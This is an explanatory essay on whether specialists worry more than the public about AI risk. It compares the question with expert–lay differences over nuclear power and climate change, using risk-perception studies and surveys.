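# Expert concern about AI risk compared with climate change, nuclear power and disinformation

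## The claim and the comparisons it can mean

Many of the researchers and executives who develop artificial intelligence have warned that it could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction. People who take these warnings seriously often add an argument based on who is worried. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on Twitter that worry about AI differs from worry about technologies such as nuclear power and vaccines in that "people who understand it well worry more, on average, than people who don't." Graham thought the difference "worth paying attention to". He had posted the remark by 1 April 2023, the date LessWrong (2023), a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, gives for a question about it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quoted it with approval later that week in *AI #6: Agents of Change*.

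Graham's remark depends partly on a contrast with other technologies. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* recounts how scientists often complain that the public fears nuclear power and genetically modified crops out of emotion and ignorance, though the article treats this as only part of the explanation. The complaint implies that teaching people more would calm them. If Graham is right, this would not work for AI, because the people who know the most about it are more worried.

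In the LessWrong question *Is this true?* (2023), the user tailcalled asked for direct data on the claim, having seen the claim before but never any such data. Only one of the five comments offered numbers, comparing a 2022 survey of AI researchers with a 2019 report on American public opinion. The commenter called the data "very weak" and saw no large gap between the two groups on extinction. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had estimated a probability while the public had chosen a verdict from a list. Of two commenters who described people they knew, one knew AI researchers who were far more pessimistic than everybody else, and the other had heard plenty of pessimism from friends with no connection to the industry. The last two comments raised the most serious problem in the thread, a sampling problem, which is that the worried specialists a LessWrong reader knows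 may not be typical specialists.

Graham's wording is more careful than some later versions. He compares two averages, so a single dissenter does not refute him. Lehmann (2026) interviews one in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, but one person's view barely changes an average, whether it comes from a veteran like Kaplan or an alarmed scientist. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕* ("Will AI kill us? Why are those who understand it best now the most afraid?", 2026), goes further than Graham. It claims that fear rises with understanding and that ordinary people feel little. For that to be true, worry would have to increase at every level of knowledge. Graham's claim could hold even if worry peaked or dipped somewhere in the middle, as in the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", where committed people one step away from making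 a technology are surer of it than its makers. Mowshowitz, who thinks Graham is "importantly right", still allows that the people building the models may be less worried than the most worried people are.

### Four comparisons

"People who understand it well" and "people who don't" could be several different pairs of groups.

The obvious comparison is between specialists and the public. A specialist here is someone who works or does research in the field a hazard comes from, or in a field that studies the hazard. Pollsters can make this comparison fairly cheaply, but the two groups differ in much besides knowledge. Specialists in most technical fields are richer than average and more often male, and many of them earn their living from the technology in question. Scientific American's headline lists white men alongside scientists as people who play down technological risk, which is a reason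 to doubt that scientists' knowledge explains the whole gap.

A tighter comparison is between the better-informed and less-informed members of a single field, who have roughly the same training and the same stake. It is hard to decide who is better informed, because citations, seniority and familiarity with the research on a particular danger are all defensible measures and may identify different people. Disputes inside a field also don't always come from differences in information. The essay *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that the popular explanation that self-interest divides worried from unworried experts is too glib, since many of the worried have given up fortunes and the unworried presumably want to stay alive. It attributes most of the disagreement to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. If so,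 two researchers could know exactly the same facts about AI and still disagree strongly.

AI researchers can also be compared with experts in other fields, such as economists, or with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. This comparison separates knowledge of AI from a general habit of thinking carefully about risk, which the comparison with the public mixes together. It can also show whether specialists in every field rate the hazard they study higher than other people do. If virologists are the most pessimistic about pandemics and AI researchers are the most pessimistic about AI, then AI is not special in the way Graham suggests.

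Finally, one can compare the same person before and after learning more. Most readers probably take the remark to mean that they would come to worry too if they studied AI. The evidence for this tends to be testimony, which is hard to interpret. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, on a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development: "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". But Bengio was already among the best-informed people in the world a year earlier, and by his own account he changed his mind because progress had accelerated unexpectedly. His case shows a specialist responding to widely reported events, rather than a layperson becoming worried by becoming a specialist.

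### Four measures of worry

The word "worry" in Graham's remark is as loose as the word "understand". Researchers have measured concern in at least four ways.

Surveys can ask for a **probability**, the chance of some event by some date, and the choice of event and date matters a great deal. "Existential risk" means the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A "global catastrophe" is a much less severe event, one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a short period, usually five years. The reported figure also depends on the type of average. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 15.6%. A writer can therefore make the group look more worried by quoting the mean instead of the median.

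Researchers can ask people for a **ranking** of dangers. A ranking shows which danger a person puts first, but not how worried they are about any of them. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse and someone who expects a mild nuisance can rank the same five dangers in the same order.

They can ask about the **balance of risks and benefits**, meaning whether AI will do more good or more harm. The answer depends on hopes as much as fears, and a specialist may see both larger dangers and larger gains than the public does. Graham's claim could then be true of probabilities but false of the balance.

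Or they can ask about **support for restrictions**, such as a law, a ban or a pause. People support restrictions for many reasons. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter spoke of existential dangers. In the interviews in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a few of the expert signatories shared that focus, among them James Koppel, but many were far more preoccupied with existing problems. Many readers nevertheless took the signatures as evidence of existential fear. Koppel described the letter as an attempt to gather as many people as possible on common ground. The list of names is therefore nearly useless as an estimate of how likely its signatories thought a catastrophe was.

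Worry in the everyday sense is a feeling that underlies all four, but none of them captures it very well. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a 2020 study of public opinion in eight countries, compared the sentiments in people's descriptions of AI with their expectations of its effect on society. The two overlapped only in part, and the study recommends measuring both. Mowshowitz similarly reports that the terror he feels goes up and down much more than his estimate of the probability does.

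A hypothetical respondent shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Maria, a machine-learning researcher, gives a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century and a 15% chance that it leaves the world worse off but still inhabited. In the remaining 80% of cases, she expects large improvements in medicine, science and living standards. She worries most about disinformation, meaning false content that people spread on purpose (misinformation also includes false content spread by mistake). She has already seen people use AI to make disinformation, while extinction seems unlikely and remote to her.

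A pollster who asks Maria for a probability will classify her as alarmed, and with reason. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Maria's five per cent, applied to eight billion people, gives 400 million expected deaths, and no aviation regulator would let an aircraft fly with those odds. A pollster who asks about the balance of good and harm will classify her as relaxed, because she expects AI to do more good. If asked which danger worries her most, she will say disinformation, and a journalist could report that AI researchers care more about fake videos than about the end of the world. None of these three answers shows whether she supports restrictions on AI. She might back a law on labelling AI-made video but refuse to sign any call for a pause.

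Each of these answers is honest and clear-headed. A survey of a thousand people like Maria would support both a headline that every AI researcher sees a real chance of extinction and one that every AI researcher expects AI to be good for the world.

Maria might have a neighbour, Tom, who expects AI to take his job and do more harm than good, but who puts the chance of extinction at nearly zero. Maria is more worried than Tom if worry is measured by the probability of extinction, but less worried if it is measured by the balance of risks and benefits. A writer who takes the specialists' figure from one kind of question and the public's from another can therefore make either group look more worried. Whether a given probability is alarming also depends on what it is compared with. Mowshowitz wrote that he would be celebrating if he thought the chance of doom was only 15%.

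### Knowing how to build it and knowing how it does harm

The word "understand" is also a problem because it can refer to two kinds of knowledge. An engineer at a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, has building knowledge, which includes how to get a very large model to learn. Hazard knowledge covers how a technology does damage: how a system could come to pursue goals that nobody intended, how much a model's advice would help an amateur make a pathogen, whether false stories change anybody's vote. These questions belong to different disciplines, and an excellent engineer may have read nothing on any of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), makes the point with an analogy from computing, that a software developer isn't necessarily an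 expert in cybersecurity.

Expertise in the wrong subject can mislead. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, and the bomb worked by nuclear fission.

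The distinction matters for comparing hazards, because "specialist" refers to different kinds of people in different fields. Nuclear engineers build reactors. Climate scientists study warming, and their field's closest counterpart to a reactor designer would be someone who designs coal-fired power stations. Disinformation researchers also study the harm, while propagandists produce it. AI researchers are mostly builders, with a smaller group who study the dangers. So when AI researchers are more or less worried than climate scientists, part of the difference may come from comparing people who build a technology with people who study a hazard. Graham's own comparison with nuclear power is fairer in this respect, since it can compare AI researchers with nuclear engineers, who also build the technology in question.

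Some arguments from expert alarm appeal to the experts' track record, which is a separate credential from either kind of knowledge. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) asks readers to choose between experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong for a decade, and experts who say outlandish things and have been right. This argument has force, but a record of predicting AI's capabilities is only indirect evidence about its effects on people. The strength of the record also depends on the comparison group. Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that the worriers had foreseen AI progress much better than the general public, but he was less sure that they had done better than researchers in the subfield that produced the advances.

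### Who joins and who answers

A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joined them or who answered the survey, rather than by what they know. The LessWrong commenters noticed this problem at once. Some people went into machine learning because they had read about its dangers on LessWrong, so their worry came before their expertise. One commenter wanted a control group of machine-learning researchers who had reached gloomy conclusions without that influence. Another asked how the person making the comparison knew the AI people and how they knew everyone else. Someone who meets researchers through a forum about AI risk and laypeople through family will find the researchers more worried, whatever is true of researchers in general.

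Selection can make specialists more worried than the public even when what they learn makes them less worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and that people who already put it at 10% enter the field to do something about it. If years of work bring them down to 6%, their estimate is still three times the public's, as Graham would predict.

Selection can also push the other way. Mowshowitz doubts that a maximally worried person would build an AI model at all. He says a builder who was that worried would have good reasons to keep quiet, since admitting it could endanger the project and invite charges of hypocrisy. But he also knows a few people who joined Anthropic, a frontier lab, because they were very worried and thought their presence would help. Nobody can determine which of these effects is stronger by reasoning alone.

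Surveys can also be biased by non-response, since the views of invited people who did not answer are unknown. Researchers who consider talk of extinction silly may ignore the invitation while frightened colleagues respond, which would make concern look more common than it is. Frightened researchers may instead stay silent for fear of ridicule, which would have the opposite effect. It is possible to calculate limits on how far the missing answers could move a result, but not to tell the direction from the completed forms alone.

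## Nuclear power: how specialists and the public differ

Graham named nuclear power as a technology that people worry about less the better they understand it. The best-known evidence for this comes from a small study by psychologists at Decision Research, an institute in Eugene, Oregon, in the late 1970s. The study concerned civil reactors. Nuclear weapons are a different hazard, because forecasting nuclear war mostly means forecasting what governments will do. A person can consistently think reactors very safe and war quite likely. Weapons matter to the dispute over reactors mainly because they affect how people feel about anything nuclear.

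### Thirty hazards in order

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, surgery, swimming and nuclear power, from least to most risky. Participants then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers urged participants to keep adjusting the scores until they seemed right.

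Three of the groups were laypeople from the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), a body of college students, and the Active Club (a business and service club). All three thought motorcycles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty items, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, reproduces the experts' list, on which nuclear power comes twentieth, just behind railways and ahead of food colouring.

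There were only 15 experts, and *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) describes them as a heterogeneous group and the laypeople as convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. The experts worked in risk assessment, and few if any were nuclear engineers. Self-interest is therefore a poor explanation for their low ranking of nuclear power's risk, but the ranking also reveals little about what reactor designers thought. The experts were not generally relaxed about risk, since they rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power as riskier than the lay groups did.

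### Deaths, dread and disaster

Perhaps the laypeople and the experts meant different things by "risky". To find out, the researchers compared the ratings with technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The correlation between ratings and deaths, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was .92 for the experts, .62 for the League members, .56 for the Active Club and .50 for the students. The experts seemed to use "risk" to mean annual deaths. The laypeople took deaths into account too, but something else also affected their ratings.

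One possible explanation was the potential for disaster. The researchers asked people to estimate the deaths in an average year and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one. Multiplying the two gives each person's estimate for a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, excluding later cancers, and had put the odds against it at about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running. *Rating the Risks* concludes that disaster potential explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's death toll and its perceived risk. Disaster potential explains less about the other items, most of which can't kill many people at once.

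The researchers also had all four groups rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all of them. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, scored much better. Across the thirty hazards, the nine qualities tended to fall into two clusters, which Slovic later called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". One formula closely predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings, with a correlation of .95. It used dread, the likelihood that a mishap would kill, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

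The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, even though the experts had scored those qualities much as the laypeople had. They agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but did not count this when rating its risk. So part of the gap between experts and the public is a disagreement about what "risk" should cover. The rest is a disagreement about facts, especially how many people an accident would kill.

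The experts used "risk" in their profession's normal sense. Risk analysts usually measure a risk by its expected value, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, as Hansson explains in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. One of the examples is a meltdown that kills 50,000 people and has a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor per year. Its expected value is 0.0005 deaths a year, about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents. The Reactor Safety Study's worst case works out at roughly one expected death every 600 years for the whole country, at a time when cars were killing some 50,000 Americans a year. Anyone who ranks hazards this way will rank nuclear power low unless they distrust the probabilities.

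Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, suggest that nuclear weapons may explain why people dread reactors but not X-ray machines. They also point to the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. For example, an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying waste in a salt bed, by showing that each way it could leak is improbable, may leave them thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, trace the dread to images that have surrounded radioactivity since its discovery and that the bomb made real. They add that the American weapons programme's mishandling of its own waste produced a profound distrust of plans to store waste. Some of the public's concern about the civil industry is therefore a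 response to what the military did.

### Whether the experts were right

The ranking study could not test whether experts judged the risk of nuclear power accurately, because there was no reliable count of deaths to compare their answers with. The technical estimate came from models, and experts who agreed with it may simply have read it. Slovic and colleagues decline to say whether experts or the public had the more accurate view of reactor risk, but they give reasons for doubting the experts. For example, seven internationally known engineers each predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study praised the work but said it was "certain" that the study understated its margins of error.

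*Facts vs. Fears* quotes a more general objection from the physicist John Holdren. Reactors are so complicated that a safety analysis could easily contain a serious mistake, and the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the tiny accident probability the analysis gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million per year. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something and the true figure is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 11 in a million, or eleven times the original estimate. On this argument, a layperson who knows nothing about reactors but knows that experts have made mistakes before has a respectable reason to worry more than the official figures warrant.

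Opponents of nuclear power often expected a serious accident within their lifetimes to kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Holdren's argument supports a higher accident probability than the official one, but it doesn't support these or any other particular death tolls.

### The case against the expert–lay gap

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence for the common beliefs that experts judge risk differently from laypeople and more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics, such as gender and education, that are themselves associated with higher or lower ratings of risk. The evidence on accuracy was especially thin. According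 to Wright and colleagues, only one study before theirs, the one with the 15 experts, had checked experts' and laypeople's ratings of risk against real death rates.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg disputed the explanation as well as the evidence. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that dread explains little of perceived risk once researchers measure it properly, that novelty matters little, and that the standard model leaves most of the variation unexplained. This is compatible with a correlation of .95 because that figure describes group averages, which remove the disagreements between individuals. A formula can predict very well which hazards the League of Women Voters will fear most and still predict poorly which of its members will fear nuclear power.

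Newer work on energy choices could support the dread account. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes a study in the journal Energy Policy in which researchers gave people information about the emissions and health risks of different technologies and asked them to design an electricity supply that would halve emissions by 2050. The researchers estimated that people would support much more nuclear power if dread disappeared and opinion followed actual risk. This suggests that something besides the health statistics reduces support for nuclear power, though Sjöberg disputes that dread is the right name for it.

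Sjöberg also rejects the idea that experts judge risk with cool objectivity. In general, their risk perception has the same structure and level as everyone else's, but they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from a European project on culture and disasters, describes an example from Sjöberg's earlier work with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg. Specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as high as the public did.

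These specialists were less calm about radon than about reactors and nuclear waste, so their calm was specific to particular hazards and not a general effect of knowing about radiation. The result fits Sjöberg's idea that responsibility lowers the risk rating, because nobody runs a radon industry. It also fits a less cynical explanation, that the specialists followed the evidence on deaths. Radon causes lung cancer in ordinary homes every year, whereas well-run reactors and waste stores release very little radioactive material. This example can't show which explanation is right.

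Slovic moved some way towards the critics in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999). He argued that emotion, ideology and values influence scientists' views of risk as well as the public's, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise.

### A larger survey, and what survives

A better test of the gap itself comes from Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large nuclear facilities. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed five groups there around 1990 for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear work for the US government, paid for the research, and political scientists at the University of New Mexico carried it out. The scientists surveyed belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society, and worked in fields from physics to medicine.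 About 70% of those invited replied, a good rate for a postal survey. The researchers asked respondents how risky each stage of handling nuclear waste was and whether they agreed with three statements about radiation.

| Group | Respondents | Average correct answers, out of 3 | Seeing "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in transporting waste | Seeing the same in permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
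| General public | 1,098 | 0.87 | 65% | 56% |
| Sierra Club members (environmentalists) | 947 | 1.35 | 71% | 69% |
| Business association members | 821 | 1.46 | 37% | 35% |
| State legislators | 98 | 1.41 | 27% | 27% |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 2.27 | 28% | 25% |

The public was more than twice as likely as the scientists to see a lot of risk. The samples are large enough that chance can't explain this gap, so the complaint about 15 experts and some students doesn't apply to it. The table does not support the idea that knowledge produced the gap. Legislators knew far less about radiation than scientists but gave nearly the same ratings. Environmentalists knew about as much as the legislators but were more alarmed than the public. Legislators and business people were presumably closer to the scientists than to the average resident in income and sex, which is the kind of confounding that Rowe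 and Wright complain of.

Within each group, people who answered more of the radiation questions correctly saw less risk. The pattern held in four of the five groups, all but legislators, after the researchers allowed for age, income, education, ideology, trust and many other opinions. But it was weak, and people who scored one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) rated the risk only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower on average. The true effect could be larger, because some of the opinions that the researchers allowed for may themselves depend on knowledge. It could also be smaller, because the correct answers were all reassuring, and a respondent who viewed nuclear power favourably could have guessed them without knowing any biology. Those answers were that radiation from bombs has not created new species, that man-made radiation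 has the same effects as natural radiation, and that the body can repair radiation damage.

Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a university near a nuclear plant. They found that supporters and opponents knew the facts about nuclear power equally well, but supporters had more trust in what government and industry told them.

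The gap also depends on the question asked. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste. The public averaged 8.45 and the scientists 7.66. The scientists rated waste well above their average for six other hazards, including handguns and coal power. Although they saw much less danger than the public did, they wanted the government to act almost as urgently. All five groups were more willing to raise their estimate of the risk in response to new information than to lower it, even when the information came from the same neutral source. This tendency was much weaker among scientists than among the public.

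### Differences among the specialists

Averages across all scientists hide differences between fields. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people as in the Colorado and New Mexico survey. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They were also more opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented, and they wanted stricter environmental management.

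It isn't obvious which of these groups understands nuclear risk best. A physicist or engineer is more likely to know how a reactor or waste container could fail, while a biologist is more likely to know how a failure would affect the human body. If biologists count as the experts, concern about nuclear power rises with expertise, as Graham says it does for AI, but if engineers count instead, it falls.

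Employers also mattered, independently of discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for federal organisations. Sjöberg's rule about people who manage a risk could explain this pattern, but it could also arise because people choose their employers. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, which also drew on members of the scientific society in those two states, reports that men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women, and that differences in scientific training did not account for the gap. A profession with more men will therefore appear less worried about nuclear risk, regardless of its members' knowledge.

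Unlike these surveys, a large project on American elites by the political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter looked separately at people who work on energy for a living. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power* (1983), report that 95% of the project's 279 energy scientists favoured developing nuclear power, and 70% wanted to proceed rapidly. One in five thought the risks unacceptable, so at least 15% must have supported some development despite holding that view.

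The same article covers 274 people who influenced American nuclear policy, whom the researchers surveyed by post in October 1980. Among the outside experts, many of them at national laboratories and nuclear service firms, 95% favoured development and one in eight found the risks unacceptable. All 12 leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups found them unacceptable. Support seems to have been a little lower among scientists in general. The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books* cites polls, collected by the physicist Bernard Cohen, in which 89% of all scientists and 95% of those in energy-related fields favoured nuclear power. This small difference is consistent with Graham's contrast, with more support among those closer to the technology.

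*Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) argues that some elite groups' concern about nuclear risk partly stands in for a deeper criticism of American society. This may be true of activists, but it is less convincing for scientists. In the Colorado and New Mexico survey, how liberal or conservative legislators were helped predict the risk they perceived, but this was not true of scientists once the researchers controlled for other opinions.

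Before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Lichter and Rothman polled 1,000 scientists and engineers from Who's Who listings. They reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* (1986) that those polled endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one. Among the experts cited on television news, critics outnumbered supporters by more than five to one, so people who followed the news in the 1980s could easily have believed that most specialists opposed nuclear power. Anti-nuclear scientists published less in academic journals than their colleagues and much more in popular magazines. Lichter and Rothman were making a case against the press, but their numbers illustrate the sampling problem that the LessWrong commenters raised about AI.

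Most scientists and engineers surveyed a year after Chernobyl still rated nuclear plants as safe. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) reports two 1987 surveys that asked respondents to rate the plants' safety from 1 to 7. Of 500 scientists from a standard directory, 72% gave a score of 5 or more, as did 65% of the scientists and 69% of the engineers among Scientific American subscribers. These majorities look smaller than six to one, but the scale was different, so it is impossible to say whether confidence had fallen.

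### Public support today

Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* draws on more than forty polls from the months after the reactor accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Six months after the accident, most Americans still believed that nuclear power could be safe enough to keep using, though large majorities would have preferred coal or solar energy. Public opposition grew in the early 1980s, while most specialists stayed in favour.

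Public support has since recovered considerably. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found in May 2026 that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy and 23% opposed it. Bisconti calls this a return to a record high, which implies that support had slipped in between. The survey comes from a firm that specialises in nuclear polling, and its two figures add up to 100%, so no respondents are counted as undecided. Much of the support is mild. 30% of respondents were strongly in favour and 5% were strongly opposed, so nearly two thirds had no strong view either way.

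The gap between specialists' and the public's approval of nuclear power has probably narrowed. Approval among energy scientists was already 95% around 1980 and could hardly rise. With public approval at 77%, the gap could not exceed 23 points even if every specialist were in favour. A firmer answer would need a current survey that asked both groups the same question, as the Pew Research Center's did in 2015.

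Support for nuclear power doesn't show that the public now sees less danger in reactors. Bisconti's respondents answered at a time of high concern about energy, and people can come to favour nuclear power because the alternatives look worse, without changing their minds about the chance of an accident. League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power first for risk in the 1970s, but a poll on whether people favour it can't show where they would rank its risk today.

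## Climate change: how specialists and the public differ

Specialists are more worried about climate change than the public is, whereas energy scientists were less worried than the public about nuclear reactors. AI is therefore not the only hazard for which concern could rise with expertise, although Graham's contrast between AI and nuclear power and vaccines doesn't depend on AI being the only one.

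Most of the well-known surveys of climate scientists didn't ask about worry at all. They asked whether humans are causing the warming.

### Agreement on the cause

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published the best-known of these surveys in 2009. They invited more than 10,000 Earth scientists, mostly at American institutions, and 3,146 (about 31%) replied. They asked whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing average global temperatures, and 82% said yes. Among the 77 respondents who worked in climate science and had published most of their recent papers on climate change, 97% said yes. Only 47% of economic geologists agreed, compared with 58% of the American public in a Gallup poll from the same period. Economic geologists study ores and fuels, so they know a lot about the Earth but not especially about its climate, and some of them depend on industries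 that a climate policy would hurt.

*Consensus on consensus*, by Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), compares this survey with more than a dozen other estimates, including an early one by Gallup and a later one by Carlton and colleagues. It counts as experts only scientists who have published peer-reviewed climate research, and concludes that 90% to 100% of them accept that humans are causing recent warming. Several of the researchers behind the paper had run the surveys they were defending. Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked a more demanding question in *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, a PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency survey that 1,868 scientists answered. Ten years after Doran's first survey, Myers, Doran and colleagues invited 10,929 Earth scientists to take a new one for *Consensus revisited* (2021), and 2,780 replied. The figures below for the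 four older surveys come from Cook and colleagues.

| Survey | Statement | Agreement in the wider sample | Agreement among the most specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (1991) | Human-induced greenhouse warming is now occurring | 66% of 400 members of two American scientific societies | 67% of 97 doing research on global warming |
| Doran and Zimmerman (2009) | Human activity is a significant factor in changing temperatures | 82% of 3,146 Earth scientists | 97% of 77 active climate researchers |
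| Verheggen and colleagues (2014) | Human greenhouse gases caused over half of the warming since the mid-20th century | 84% of 1,461 scientists | 89% of 623 with more than ten climate papers |
| Carlton and colleagues (2015) | Temperatures have risen, and human activity is a significant factor | 92% of 698 university scientists | 97% of 306 who mainly research climate change |
| Myers and colleagues | The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 91% in the group that agreed least | 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts |

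The first row is an exception because in 1991 people researching global warming were no more convinced than other members of their professional societies. Gallup's sample included only 97 of them, so the survey could have failed to detect a difference of several points, but there was no gap as large as the later one between Earth scientists and climate researchers. That later gap then shrank, largely because other scientists became more convinced. Among meteorologists, agreement rose from 64% in Doran's first survey to 91% in the second, though the first figure comes from just 36 people. This is roughly what one would expect if the evidence got stronger and climate researchers recognized this first.

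The five-point gap in Verheggen's survey is small, and the sampling may explain much of it. The researchers invited about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science, to make sure they heard the main criticisms. According to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (2015), this group made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half of the group had never published on climate change in a peer-reviewed journal. If everyone in this group rejected the statement, agreement among the other respondents would be about 88%, nearly the same as among the well-published scientists.

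The economist Richard Tol argued that the consensus was much less uniform, and drew estimates from 7% to 100% out of studies of it. The 7% was bound to be low because it came from people whom Verheggen's team had classified as unconvinced. Tol also challenged a 2013 study in which Cook's team read 11,944 abstracts of climate papers. Only 4,014 took a position on the cause of warming, and 97% of those endorsed a human one. Counting the abstracts that took no position as non-endorsements brings the figure below 35%. Cook and colleagues reply that by this method geologists reject plate tectonics, since hardly any current papers explicitly affirm it. They are right, but the 97% is a looser measure than people often assume, because it includes abstracts that only imply that humans are causing warming, without saying how much of it.

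None of these percentages measures concern. A scientist can be certain that burning coal warms the planet and still expect people to adapt at modest cost. Stenhouse and colleagues (2014) also asked members of the American Meteorological Society how harmful they expected warming to be. Those with more climate expertise expected more harm. But members' politics, and what they believed other scientists thought, predicted their answers better than expertise did.

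Specialists and the American public can be compared fairly on the cause of warming, because the Pew Research Center offers survey respondents the same statement that Myers and colleagues use to report their result, that warming is happening "mostly because of human activity such as burning fossil fuels". The National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans chose this statement in Pew's newest survey, compared with 98.7% of the confirmed experts. Another 22% of Americans chose natural patterns. The size of the gap depends on the answer options, though. In the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 59% of Americans said warming is mostly human-caused when asked to assume that it was happening.

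### What IPCC authors expect

Asking specialists about the future is a better way to find out what they fear. Several groups have surveyed specialists who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel's three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways of reducing emissions.

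In October 2021 the journal Nature sent a survey to the 233 living scientists who wrote the latest physical science report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 92 replied (Scientific American, *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming*, 2021). Six in ten respondents expected warming of at least 3 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to aim for between 1.5 and 2 °C. In the survey, 88% thought global warming was a crisis, and more than 60% said they felt anxiety, grief or other distress about it. Just under half had reconsidered a major decision because of it, such as where to live or whether to have children.

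This question is much closer to everyday worry than a question about causes is. An unworried scientist might not bother to answer it, and two authors wrote to Nature to object that the poll was about opinions instead of science.

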